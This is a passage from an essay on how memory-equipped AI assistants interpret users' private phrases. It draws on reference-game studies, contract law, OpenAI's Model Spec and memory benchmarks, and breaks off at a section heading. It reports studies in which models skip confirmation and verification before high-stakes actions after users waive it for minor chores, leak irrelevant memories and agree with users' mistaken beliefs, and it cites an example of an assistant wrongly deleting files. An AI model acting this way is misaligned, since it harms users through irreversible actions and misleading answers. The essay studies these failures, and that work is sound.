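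The length of the descriptions is better evidence. People had already shortened them by the second mention, and late in the game they used about 30 percent as many content words as at the start. GPT-5 stayed at about 90 percent. The instructions set no length limit and long messages carried no penalty, so GPT-5 had no reason to shorten its descriptions, but people under similar instructions shorten theirs anyway.

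These findings are compatible with those of Jones and colleagues. Their GPT-5 pairs went from 56 to 99 percent correct, so something in the history of the game must have helped. But they did not swap partners, so a third copy of GPT-5 with experience of the same figures might have done just as well. Each team also tested only one model, and newer models may behave differently.

### Training models to form conventions

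Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, tried to teach models to shorten repeated references. They searched 2,000 television scripts for places where someone mentions a thing at length and a later line mentions it more briefly. Training then made the model more likely to produce the brief version at the later mention and less likely to repeat the long one. Other examples discouraged the short form at the first mention, when a listener would not yet know what it meant.

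The test was a reference game without pictures. The speaker described one of four everyday items, such as a dustpan, without using its name, and each item came up six times. Before this training, all the models the researchers tried, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed to form conventions. Their messages often grew longer as the game went on, and they used new words for items they had already described. After training, Google's Gemma shortened its messages by 26 percent, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and Meta's Llama by 14 percent, from 48.4 to 41.6. Human speakers shortened theirs to 17.3 characters. The comparison slightly favors people, because the researchers excluded the 35.5 percent of human games in which the speaker kept changing descriptions, probably after misreading the instructions.

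The listener in these games was another model, GPT-4o mini, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to use shorter, more consistent messages, but not that a person and a model come to share a vocabulary. Jones and colleagues describe a closer test by Vaduguru and colleagues (2025), who trained models for both success and short messages. These models formed conventions with human listeners, although the model was always the speaker.

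When a user says "send it to the team", the assistant only has to understand a phrase that the user has already shortened. Hua and colleagues note that in earlier picture games, models did nearly as well as people in the listener's role. An assistant's tendency to give long descriptions therefore does little to keep it from understanding "the team". The tendency could even help, since an assistant that replies with all three names lets the user confirm or correct them.

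### Stretching a name to something new

Past uses never cover every future case, so it matters whether a shared name extends beyond the things the partners have discussed. It could work like a person's name, which belongs to one individual and gives no information about similar people. Or agreeing on a name could change how both partners think about a range of similar things.

Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested these possibilities with 151 pairs of people. Each person first described 20 tangrams alone. The partners then played a reference game with ten new tangrams, each resembling two of the original 20. Five of the ten were targets in every block, and the other five were targets only once. Afterwards, the players described the original 20 again, without feedback.

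The partners' descriptions of shapes they had never discussed became slightly more alike, by about 0.03 on a scale of similarity in meaning where 1 is the maximum. The increase seemed larger for shapes that resembled the repeated targets, but the evidence was mixed. One statistical test favoured a difference, while the estimated range for its size included zero. The researchers found a clearer pattern when they compared a player's description of a shape during the game with the same player's later description of a similar shape. Descriptions were more alike when the shapes were more alike, though similarity in wording declined unevenly as the shapes became less alike.

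This suggests that a user may reasonably expect an assistant to extend a private meaning to similar cases. For example, a user might call a document "final" when it is first ready for colleagues to comment on. If the earlier uses all concerned reports, "the final slides" probably means slides ready for comments. "The final invoice" is much less likely to carry the private meaning, because invoices don't usually go round for comments and the phrase has an established meaning in business.

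An entry that lists three names for "the team" works more like a proper name. If the user starts a new project with two other people, the entry still returns the old three. A colleague who had seen the earlier messages might guess that "the team" now means the people on the new project, because they would have learned something about how the user talks as well as whom the user meant. But the players in the experiment could freely apply a name to new things because a bad description did no harm, whereas the assistant may be sending a confidential draft. When it has a plausible guess about a new meaning, it is better for the assistant to suggest recipients than to choose them without asking.

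### A pact and a lookup

An assistant can interpret "the team" correctly without anything like a pact. It may simply look up a memory entry that links the phrase to three names and address the message to those people.

A lookup can be specific to one user. If someone swapped two users' memory entries, "the team" would immediately refer to different people. An assistant with memory could therefore pass a test like the one with invented partners, because its reading depends on whom it is talking to. But passing would not show that the user had agreed to the reading, or even knew of it. In the tangram game, each student heard the other use the name and could count on it next time. A user who has never seen the memory entry cannot count on it in the same way and won't notice if the software rewrites it.

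*According to Me* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI systems perform such lookups. Its test, ATM-Bench, contains 1,038 questions about roughly four years of personal records (6,741 emails, 3,759 images and 533 videos). One question asks for the moments when "Grace" was trying to be sneaky. Grace is a pet, and the system may have to learn this from an email before it can look for photographs of her hiding. In tests based on chat histories, by contrast, the user has usually told the assistant who or what a name refers to.

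Finding the right records is a large part of the difficulty. Mei and colleagues tested several memory systems, using the same small model to answer the questions. The model scored 51 percent on the full set with the best system and 77.8 percent when it was given the relevant records. On a harder set, where a question needs 6.3 records on average, the scores were 17.6 and 47.3 percent. Larger models did better when given the records, and GPT-5 reached 74.7 percent on the harder set.

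General-purpose agents that search the files themselves have since done better than the memory systems. The test's code repository, *ATM-Bench* (Mei, 2026), lists scores on the hard set from 22.9 to 39.7 percent for models available in spring 2026, with GPT-5.2 at the top. *MemSteer* (2026), an October paper on improving memory systems, uses the test because scores on two older tests of conversational memory are close to their ceiling.

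Working out who "the team" is should be easier than answering most of these questions, since one good entry is enough. But the test also covers recognising when the records don't contain the answer, which the assistant needs to be able to do. *Multimodal Memory Puzzles*, by Mei, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks which wine they ordered at a restaurant. The records show the restaurant and the food but not the wine, so the system should decline to answer. An assistant that finds five colleagues on a project but no record of what the user calls them is in a similar position, because it has found some likely recipients but doesn't know whether they are who the user means by "the team".

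### Whether a lookup is enough for the law

The test in section 1-303 is objective, so nobody has to prove that both parties had a pact in mind. Suppose a new clerk at the bakery from the earlier example checks the order book and sees that the café's "usual" has meant 30 rolls for a year. The clerk has never spoken to the café's owner and has no pact with her. The bakery and the café still have a course of dealing, which the clerk learns about from the order book.

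The law does not require two matching states of mind, and a court could hold McKittrick to what his words reasonably conveyed, whatever he privately intended. A court therefore does not need to settle what a language model understands, even if somebody at the bakery once understood the phrase and perhaps nothing on the assistant's side ever did. It can ask what the assistant did with the phrase and whether the user had a fair chance to see it.

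A lookup therefore isn't a course of dealing, but the entry it retrieves can record one. If the user repeatedly saw the three names and kept using the phrase, those exchanges could satisfy the definition by analogy, even if the assistant only ever retrieved an entry. If the software inferred the names from the user's emails, as with Grace, the entry records no earlier dealings between the user and the assistant. It may still be right, and may give the assistant reason to know what the user means, but it is evidence about the user's life that the user has never accepted as the meaning of an instruction.

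## Whether a remembered meaning should decide an instruction

Suppose the memory entry for "the team" records real dealings. The user saw the three names on all eleven messages and never objected, and after six months of silence the same instruction arrives. The argument for simply following the entry has three premises:

1. An instruction means what the user means by it.
2. Past usage is the best evidence of what the user means.
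3. Acting on the best evidence serves the user better than asking.

Good human assistants handle most small requests this way, and anyone who has worked with a colleague who double-checks everything will see the appeal. But the argument depends on all three premises, and the premise about asking holds only when a mistake would do little harm.

### What the user means

Agency law supports the first premise, since an agent has no meaning of its own to set against the principal's. OpenAI takes a similar view in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on October 29, 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report on the revision, explains that a model following an instruction should understand who is trying to achieve what, not just read the words literally. The reason, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec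 for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models now take more consequential actions, often in situations that their instructions don't address.

What a user means by an instruction is different from what the user would want after more thought. If a user says "the team" to mean three colleagues, and the assistant thinks a fourth person should also see the draft, adding her would replace the instruction with the assistant's own judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. OpenAI's answer is that the model may raise a consideration but may not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts.

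A remembered private meaning may decide what an instruction means if the entry records how the user has used the words. An entry such as "prefers small audiences" should not, because the assistant could use it to shorten any list of recipients, including one the user had typed out in full.

A harder objection is that people should be able to use a word in its ordinary sense without first telling the assistant to ignore months of past usage. Suppose the user who usually says "final" to mean ready for comments types "send the final version to the client" and means "final" in the ordinary sense. If the remembered meaning decides the instruction, the client gets a draft, and the user may not understand why.

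*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), a German article about OpenAI's new memory rules, reports that preferences a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority. This rule protects a user who writes "everyone on the Team list". It doesn't help with "final", because someone has to decide what the explicit instruction means before the rule can apply. The user has explicitly asked for the draft if "final" has its private meaning, and for the finished document if it has its ordinary one.

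Something else therefore has to protect the user. The recipient is one clue, since all the earlier "final" documents went to colleagues and this one is going to a client. The assistant can also describe the file before sending it, as in "This is the version your colleagues are still commenting on". A user who meant the finished document will then notice the problem, even without knowing that the assistant had a private meaning on record.

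### How good the evidence is

Past usage may be weak evidence even when it is the best available. Something in the present conversation may outweigh it, just as express terms prevail over a course of dealing under the UCC.

Six months without the phrase might mean that its use has lapsed because the project ended and the group broke up, or only that there was nothing to send. The silence alone doesn't show which. People do keep their names for groups for years, and a habit that lasted eight months has already outlived many others, so the chance of a lapse is probably low in any one month, though it adds up over time.

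The setting can also change. KIberblick describes an example from the Model Spec in which an assistant pays a user's bills automatically but should ask before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed. The earlier payments are excellent evidence that the user wants this supplier paid, but however many there were, they are not evidence that the user wants money sent to the new account.

OpenAI also warns against treating a request made in one particular context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. This is harder to apply to the "team" example than to a single message, because the user has never said that the phrase has a fixed meaning but has used it consistently eleven times. The Spec separately distinguishes what a user said from what the model inferred. The entry would count as an inference, so the assistant should need less contrary evidence to set it aside than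 if the user had dictated it.

Past usage is usually good evidence of what an instruction means, and sometimes the best available. Whether the assistant should act on it depends on what would happen if that reading were wrong.

### The cost of a wrong guess

To compare acting with asking, the assistant needs a probability that the user still means the three colleagues. A simple way to get one is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened on *s* occasions out of *n*, the rule gives the chance that it will happen next time as

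(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that there is some fixed rate *r* at which the user means the three colleagues, and that before any evidence every value of *r* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Eleven uses out of eleven make high values of *r* more plausible, in proportion to *r*¹¹. The average of *r*, weighted in this way, is

∫ *r*¹² d*r* / ∫ *r*¹¹ d*r* = (1/13) / (1/12) = 12/13 ≈ 0.92

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. With no history, the rule gives one half. That suits a choice between two readings that would otherwise seem equally likely.

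The rule doesn't allow for time, so the calculation needs a second step. Assume a 3 percent chance each month that the usage has lapsed. The chance that it has survived six months is 0.97⁶, or about 0.83, which lowers the probability to

0.92 × 0.83 ≈ 0.77

In the remaining 23 percent of cases, assume that the user means the list of forty.

Now assume that answering a question costs the user 0.5, a message that reaches too few people costs 1, and a confidential message that reaches all forty costs 100. The units are arbitrary and only the ratios matter. A cost of 1 is roughly the trouble of noticing that someone was left out and forwarding the file. The expected costs are then

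- send to the three colleagues: 0.23 × 1 = 0.23
- send to the list of forty: 0.77 × 100 = 77
- ask first: 0.5

The assistant should send the draft to the three colleagues without asking.

Apart from the record of eleven uses out of eleven, every input here is an assumption: the equal starting chances, the monthly 3 percent, the three costs and the idea that a user who doesn't mean the three must mean the forty. Asking becomes the better choice only when the probability of the private meaning drops below one half, which would take about twenty months of silence at 3 percent a month.

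The number of uses matters little. A single confirmed use gives a probability of 2/3 by Laplace's rule and 0.56 after six months, so acting on it would have an expected loss of 0.44, still slightly less than asking. Courts have had difficulty deciding how many occasions make a course of dealing, but this hardly affects the decision here, because a message that went to too few people is easy to correct. The loss from leaving people out matters more. If it were above about 2.2 instead of 1, the assistant should ask.

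### "Clear out the folder"

Suppose the same user has also said "clear out the folder" eleven times in eight months, each time meaning "delete the files permanently", and then not at all for six months. Most people would take the phrase less drastically, and might move the old files elsewhere or put them in a recoverable bin. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contained a similar example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The deletion in that example is an obvious blunder, but this user has meant permanent deletion eleven times before.

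The record is the same as before, so the probability of the private meaning is again 0.77. Assume that a wrong permanent deletion costs 100, and that leaving the files recoverable when the user wanted them gone costs 1, since the user has to repeat the request. The expected costs are

- delete permanently: 0.23 × 100 = 23
- follow the ordinary reading: 0.77 × 1 = 0.77
- ask first: 0.5

This time the assistant should ask, even though the evidence for the private meaning is just as good as it was for "the team". So the third premise is false as a general claim, because whether acting on the best evidence serves the user better than asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as on how good the evidence is.

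A longer history would hardly help. Deleting silently is better than asking only if the chance of error is below 0.5/100, or one in two hundred. Under Laplace's rule, a perfect record over *n* uses leaves an error chance of 1/(*n* + 2), so the user would need to have used the phrase at least 199 times, most recently only moments ago. At 3 percent a month, the chance of a lapse alone would exceed one in two hundred after about five days.

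Even an explicit definition might not justify deleting without asking. Suppose the user once typed "when I say clear out, I mean delete permanently", which settles what the phrase meant at the time. If usages lapse at 3 percent a month, there would still be a 17 percent chance after six months that this one had lapsed, and deletion would carry an expected loss of about 17. People probably abandon their own definitions more slowly than that, but the monthly rate would have to be below one in a thousand before the assistant could safely delete without asking.

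The choice between asking and following the ordinary reading is much closer, at 0.5 against 0.77, and small changes in the assumptions reverse it. If finding the files still in the bin costs the user less than 0.65, moving them there beats asking. Questions can also fail, because people who see a lot of confirmation boxes press "yes" out of habit. Suppose 2 percent of the users who don't want a permanent deletion confirm it anyway. Asking then costs

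0.5 + 0.23 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.96

which is more than the ordinary reading.

A sensible assistant might therefore put the files in the bin and reply, "They're in the bin. Shall I delete them permanently?" If the user meant deletion, they can confirm with one word, and if not, the files can still be restored. But if the files are customer records that the user has promised to erase by tonight, the harm from leaving them in the bin could be far greater than 1, particularly if the user never reads the reply. It would then be better to ask first.

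### Four rules compared

A developer could build an assistant to handle remembered meanings in any of four ways. The assistant could always apply the remembered meaning, presume it applies unless the context shows otherwise, ask the user every time, or ignore it unless the user invokes it, for instance by writing "the usual team". The expected costs below are based on the figures above.

| Rule | "Send it to the team" | "Clear out the folder" |
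|---|---|---|
| Memory decides | 0.23 | 23 |
| Memory creates a presumption, and nothing rebuts it | 0.23 | 23 |
| Memory prompts a question | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Memory is ignored unless invoked, and the assistant takes the ordinary reading | 77 | 0.77 |

Letting memory decide gives the same phrase the same result every time and saves the most effort on small, frequent requests. But it leads to a loss of 23 in the deletion case and prevents the assistant from responding to obvious signs of a change.

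Treating the remembered meaning as a presumption leads to the same expected loss as letting it decide when the context gives no evidence of what the user meant, and a smaller one when it does. Suppose a notice of office closing dates begins "Dear all". Before reading it, the assistant thinks the private meaning is about 3.3 times as likely as the list of forty (0.77 against 0.23). Assume that a user is ten times as likely to write "Dear all" on something meant for everybody as on something meant for the three colleagues. The odds are then about three to one in favour of the list, and the probability of the private meaning falls to 0.25. The closing dates aren't confidential, so assume that sending them to people who didn't need them is a loss of only 1. The expected loss is 0.75 for sending the notice to the three colleagues, 0.5 for asking and 0.25 for sending it to all forty. The assistant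 should therefore send it to everyone, which it couldn't do if the remembered meaning always decided the instruction.

Asking every time is safe but tiresome for the user. Asking on each of the eleven earlier occasions would have put a total burden of 5.5 on the user, mostly to confirm something the user had already made clear. An occasional question has a benefit that the table leaves out, because the answer refreshes the record and lets the assistant rely on it for the next few months without asking again.

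Ignoring memory unless the user invokes it best protects plain speech. Like Schwartz and Scott's linguistic default, though, it helps only people who have noticed that they are using a private meaning. The figure of 77 is a little unfair to the rule, because an assistant without any history could still hesitate before sending a confidential draft to forty people. If it asked first, the loss would be 0.5, though it could have found the answer in its own records.

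The presumption is the best of the four, but only as a rule about meaning. Under it, the assistant would infer that "clear out" probably means permanent deletion, but a separate rule about losses would still require it to ask. In Klass's terms, the first is a rule of interpretation and the second a rule of construction. Together, the two rules would result in a loss of 0.23 for "the team" and 0.5 for the folder.

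An assistant needs only a rough estimate of how much harm a mistake would do, which helps because it may not know that a draft is confidential or that a folder holds the only copy of something. In the deletion case, acting on memory is 46 times as bad as asking, so the estimate could be off by a factor of ten and asking would still be better. In the "team" case the two options are closer, so a poor estimate is more likely to change what the assistant does, but neither assuming the user means the three colleagues nor asking can do much harm. The serious danger is that the assistant won't notice that an action is irreversible.

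A mixed rule is also harder for users to predict than a uniform one. A user may wonder why the assistant asks about the folder but not the draft. But the assistant asks before doing anything that can't be undone, and that explanation is short enough to learn.

### What developers tell their models

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Model Spec has a subsection, "Consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. OpenAI adopts none of the four rules. It asks the model to carry forward preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves, which favours acting on the entry for "the team". But the model should not use context merely because it is available. KIberblick reports that it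 should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, that the model has misread it or that it would reach the wrong audience.

In the calculation, the risk of outdated information corresponds to the monthly lapse rate, and the risk of reaching the wrong audience is why a mistake with the list of forty is so serious. OpenAI also says that when something is unclear, sensitive or would do serious harm if the model got it wrong, the model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. Stating the assumption is a useful middle course that the four rules leave out. "Sending this to" followed by three names takes the user a second to read, and the user has to reply only if a name is wrong.

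In another of OpenAI's examples, which 日本時事新聞 describes, a user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse later asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering the cake right away would violate the Spec by ignoring the earlier request, and refusing outright would violate it by giving that request too much weight. The model should ask whether the user intends an exception or would like to wait briefly before deciding.

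The example is a special case, so it gives little support for asking whenever memory and a new instruction conflict. The user had asked for help resisting impulses, so a short pause is what they wanted from the assistant. A user who has always meant three people by "the team" has never asked for a pause before messages go out. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several considerations support at once, so they teach little about difficult cases. That criticism seems to apply to the lava cake, and also to the bill with new bank details, since almost any careful person would check before paying it. Developers would have learned more from an example in which the remembered usage was six months old and a mistake would be moderately serious.

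Under the Spec, according to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should also cover all the likely readings of an ambiguous request where it can, and otherwise seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. Putting the files in the bin is one such alternative. When a user asks for "the final figures", the assistant can cover every reading by showing both sets, but doing the same with recipients would be a serious mistake, because the draft would go to all forty people who might count as "the team".

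OpenAI's separate rule on side effects requires the model to get explicit and specific permission for effects that burden the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or that harm others more than social norms allow. As with the rule about explicit instructions, how this one applies to "clear out" depends on what the user means. If the user means permanent deletion, losing the files is the purpose of the request, not a side effect. Otherwise, the loss is a heavy burden that nobody authorized. Since the assistant can't be certain which the user means, the cautious course is to get permission.

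All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its models in use do not yet fully follow it.

Anthropic relies less on specific rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic says that the constitution offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values and covers helpfulness to several "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the people who use them.

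Having several principals complicates the argument's first premise, that an instruction means what the user means by it. Suppose an employer's general instructions to a staff assistant define "the team" as the whole department, but one employee has used the phrase eleven times for three colleagues. Under OpenAI's rule, the employer's explicit definition prevails over a preference that the model only inferred. That seems right if the definition determines, for example, who must receive safety notices, but wrong if the employee asks the assistant to send "the team" a confidential draft. The employer probably wrote the definition without thinking of this employee's habits, and following it would expose the draft to the whole department. Asking the employee whom they mean would take little time and would not defy the employer.

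### Whether models ask at the right time

A rule that the model should ask before high-stakes actions works only if the model recognizes which actions are high-stakes. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) tested whether memory interferes with this by comparing sessions with and without memory across six leading models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6. In one group of experiments, users asked the models to skip confirmation during low-stakes coding chores. The models later skipped confirmation, and also verification, on simulated high-stakes tasks in both coding and everyday life.

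The models in the experiments seem to have treated a statement about how annoying questions are as permission to take risks. A user who says "don't ask me about these" during a minor chore is telling the assistant that questions are more of a nuisance than it had assumed. Suppose the assistant raises the loss it assigns to a question tenfold, from 0.5 to 5. It should then stop asking about "the team". But permanent deletion based on memory still has an expected loss of 23, so the user's impatience is no reason to delete without asking. The best choice is the ordinary reading, with an expected loss of 0.77, which puts the files in the bin and doesn't bother the user.

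Lampinen traces the failure both to models writing notes that generalize too far and to how models later act on those notes. Narrower wording would address the first cause. For example, "Skip confirmation when renaming test files" is much safer than "the user dislikes confirmation". The second cause is harder to remove, because a model can apply even a narrow note too broadly.

This is a problem for combining a presumption with a cost rule, since the model may use the same memory both to interpret "clear out" and to decide whether to check. An error in that memory could therefore keep the model from checking a mistaken interpretation. A developer can avoid this by keeping the check outside the model, for example with a file system that holds deleted files for thirty days regardless of what the assistant remembers. The study used simulated tasks, so it doesn't show how often deployed products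 make this mistake. But the models it tested included some of the most capable of 2026, so greater capability evidently had not eliminated it.

Models can also ask too many questions, or the wrong ones. Willison (2026) quotes a review by Theo Browne, who tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Browne told the model to make a new level for the game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours later, it had stopped work to ask him which of two file names one of its own internal reviewers used for video clips. This is one reviewer's anecdote, but it illustrates a problem that the figure of 0.5 leaves out. Browne had no way of knowing the answer, and no work was done while the model waited.

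A question is worth asking only if the user can answer it and the answer would change what the assistant does. "Just the three of you, or everyone on the Team list?" meets both conditions, because the user knows whom they meant and the answer determines who gets the draft. The assistant can ask it at the start of a long job, while the user is still at the keyboard, or continue with the rest of the work and ask when the draft is ready. The model should not have asked Browne about the clips, because it could have looked in its own files, or picked either name and changed it later.

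## How remembered meanings go wrong

The case for sending the draft without asking depended on the entry for "the team" being a record of real dealings. But an entry can be based on much less, and even a sound one can mislead when circumstances change or the assistant applies it in the wrong context.

### Five errors

- A mistaken entry was never right. One afternoon the user writes "send it to the team, just these three today", and the software records that "the team" means those three people. It has taken a one-off use for a habit.
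- A stale entry was right once. One of the three colleagues has left the company, but the entry still names her.
- A correct meaning can turn up in the wrong setting. The user also plays football, and in chats about fixtures "the team" means the other players. On Monday the assistant sends a budget draft to the goalkeeper.
- The meaning may belong to someone else. A married couple share an account, and the husband's team is a group of nurses. The assistant addresses his wife's draft to them.
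- A self-confirming entry grows out of the assistant's own mistake. The assistant guesses that "the team" means three people when the user means five, and the user doesn't notice who got the file. The software then counts that message as one more occasion on which "the team" meant three people.

A reviewer needs different information to find each kind of error. Checking the original conversation would reveal a mistaken entry but not a stale one, since the colleague was on the team at the time. The football entry is accurate and up to date, so only the subject of the new instruction shows that the entry doesn't apply. On a shared account, the reviewer needs to know who was typing. The self-confirming entry is the hardest to spot because the log of past messages supports it, and the reviewer would have to separate what the user saw and accepted from what the assistant did alone.

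### Entries that were never right

People say many things to a chatbot that sound like facts about themselves but aren't. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 2,500 real conversations of 6 to 249 turns. Human annotators checked the memories that software had extracted from them. The test covers, among other things, whether a model can separate role-play from real life. If a middle-aged professional once pretended to be a student, the student's details should not appear in a CV the assistant writes later. Similarly, a user who writes a crime story with an assistant may say "the team" forty times to mean a squad of detectives, and the assistant should not carry that meaning into the user's other conversations.

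Xiao and colleagues found that models struggled to extract traits that users had only implied, and that even the strongest models reached a limit in how well they could update memories from new conversations. The first finding is discouraging for the "team" entry, because the software must also infer a private meaning that the user has never defined.

A remark can also be sincere but apply only to the moment. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PERMA*, criticize earlier tests for assuming that hints in a conversation reveal stable preferences. Their test follows ten users through long histories with 2,166 preference details across more than 20 topics. In a "noisy" version, users are vague, switch subject or contradict themselves. One asks for the biggest conference of the week, then decides such events are too crowded and wants something low-key. Software that saved the first request as a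 lasting preference would have stored an error.

Of seven retrieval and memory systems, all using GPT-4o mini to write the answers, four did better on multiple-choice questions in the noisy version and three did worse. The best, MemOS, rose from 81 to 85 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that a contradiction makes the real preference stand out. The results are too mixed to confirm this, but if it is true, a user who corrects a list of recipients would give the software more useful information than one who never comments.

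In a second part of the test, a simulated user kept giving feedback until the answer met all their preferences. The highest success rates were 55 percent on the first attempt and 83 percent within two attempts. When a request combined several topics, these rates fell to 33 and 66 percent. A second attempt is fine for a restaurant recommendation, but it doesn't help once an email has gone to the wrong people.

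Scores on PERMA also vary with the setup. Mem0, a widely used memory system, answered 69 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly in the version without noise. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (August 2026), which used PERMA to compare memory systems, reported a score of 53 percent for Mem0 on single-topic tasks without noise.

### Entries that have gone out of date

The earlier starting point for research on stale entries is *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a 500-question test. It covers five abilities, including "knowledge updates", which means recognising that something about the user has changed and revising the memory to match. In August 2024 the researchers put 97 of the questions to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, after short series of chats, and it answered 58 percent correctly. GPT-4o answered 92 percent correctly when it could read the conversations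 directly, so most of the errors came from the memory system. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on.

*Beyond Recall* (2026) lists reported scores for memory systems of 68 to 85 percent by May 2026, and notes that every answer is a fact someone explicitly stated in the conversation. The user in the running example never stated what "the team" meant, so that meaning would not qualify as an answer.

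There is also some doubt about what counts as a good score on updates. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes a system that removes facts once they are replaced, expire or are retracted by the user. The system scored 6.4 percentage points lower on the knowledge-update questions, which the paper attributes to LongMemEval still requiring facts that the system was right to remove. The developers have an obvious interest in that explanation. But the disagreement is real, because an assistant should stop sending drafts to a colleague who has left but may still need to know that "the team" included her in March.

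Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, wanted a harder test of change, because LongMemEval spreads its updates over at most two sessions. Their benchmark, Memora, simulates the conversations of ten people over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly version averages 1,991 sessions per person and 1,171 additions, changes and deletions to what the assistant should remember. Each question comes with a list of things that a good answer must include and a list of outdated things that it must leave out. The score is

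FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

where MPA is the share of required items that the answer includes and FAA is the share of outdated items that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated items divided by the total number of items on both lists.

Suppose one of the three colleagues has left and a user asks who is on the team. The answer should include two names and leave out one, so λ is 1/3. An assistant that lists all three has an MPA of 1 and an FAA of 0, which gives

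1 − (1/3)(1 − 0) ≈ 0.67

A test that checked only for the two current names would have given full marks. Even a score of 0.67 understates the mistake if the next step is to email a confidential draft to someone who now works elsewhere.

Longer histories made the results worse. The best score for remembering facts fell from 72 out of 100 over a week to 41 over a quarter. The best score for recommendations fell from 69 to 53, and for questions that required combining several memories, from 30 to 11. Memory systems also lost more points for using outdated information, with the loss rising from 18.2 to 29.5 out of a possible 300 across the three tasks. Uddin and colleagues read 25 failed recommendations and traced 16 of them to outdated memories. In one, the system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved on from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. Failures to remember had a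 different main cause. In 18 of 25, the system had found only some of the relevant entries.

The users in Memora tell the assistant about each change at some point. But in the "team" example, a colleague may leave without the user mentioning it, so an assistant with a perfect score on Memora could still send her the draft.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that act on what they remember. Its 56 simulated users have more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appear, change or lapse between tasks such as ordering a delivery or booking a trip. The assistant has to work out these preferences from chats and purchase records, many of which are irrelevant. Each model attempted every task four times. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding in 50 percent of attempts when it could read the whole history, but it got only 34 percent of tasks right all four times. When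 it had to rely on a memory it maintained itself, these figures fell to 45 and 26 percent.

Stale or missing entries explain only part of this. When Chen and colleagues gave the models a correct list of the user's preferences, the Claude models still averaged 51 percent. They also did much worse on tasks where they first had to notice and find missing information, averaging 27 percent against 46 percent on the others. A presumption about meaning depends on the assistant asking about doubtful entries, and this safeguard is weaker if the assistant often fails to notice that an entry is doubtful. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

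### Entries used in the wrong setting

The best evidence about the football error comes from PersistBench, in which Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 human-checked samples, each pairing a question with a set of memory entries. In 200 samples, some entries come from another part of the user's life and are irrelevant to the question. Another 200 have a question with an objective answer and entries that include the user's own beliefs or traits, and the risk is that the model will simply agree with them. The remaining 100 are controls in which the model needs the memories to answer well. Without these controls, a model could get a perfect result by ignoring memory.

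A judge model scores each answer in the first two groups from 1 to 5 for improper influence, and a score of 3 or more is a failure. Each tested model answers three times per sample, and one failing answer fails the whole sample. The model answers each control question only once, and it fails if it doesn't make full use of the relevant memories.

| Model | Leakage, one run | Leakage, any of three runs | Agreement, one run | Agreement, any of three runs | Failure to use helpful memories |
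|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18% | 76% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% | 59% | 84.5% | 96% | 59% |
| Median of all 18 | 28% | 53% | 87% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The rule about repeated runs nearly doubles the median for leakage. It suits a user who asks similar questions every day and would be harmed by a single bad answer, but the single-run figure is a better guide to any one reply. If the runs were independent, Llama 4 Maverick's 32 percent would have risen to 69 percent over three runs (1 − 0.68³). The actual figure was 59 percent, so some samples must have caused failures repeatedly while others hardly ever did.

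These figures don't measure the error rate of ordinary conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions likely to make models fail, and kept the ones that caused failures in several models. When they paired the questions with memories taken at random from other samples, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. The judge was also rather strict. In a check of 52 answers, a human annotator agreed with only 68 percent of the leakage failures it flagged.

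The causes of the leaks may be more useful than the totals. When a phrase in the question matched a phrase in an irrelevant memory, the models failed 52.5 percent of the time. The football case is similar, because "the team" in a message about the budget matches "the team" in an entry about Sunday's game. The match is a good reason to retrieve the entry, but the assistant can't determine from it whether the two teams are the same.

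PersistBench counts deference to the user as a failure in its agreement samples because the questions have answers that don't depend on the user. What the user means by "the team" does depend on the user, so an assistant is right to defer to them about it. An assistant would fail in the way PersistBench measures if the user asked what "final" means in a client's contract and it answered with the user's private sense. With memory switched off, five of the models still failed about 30 percent of the agreement samples on average, so memory accounts for much of the problem but not all of it. A model that gives so much weight to its memory of the user will probably not question a mistaken entry either.

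### Somebody else's meaning

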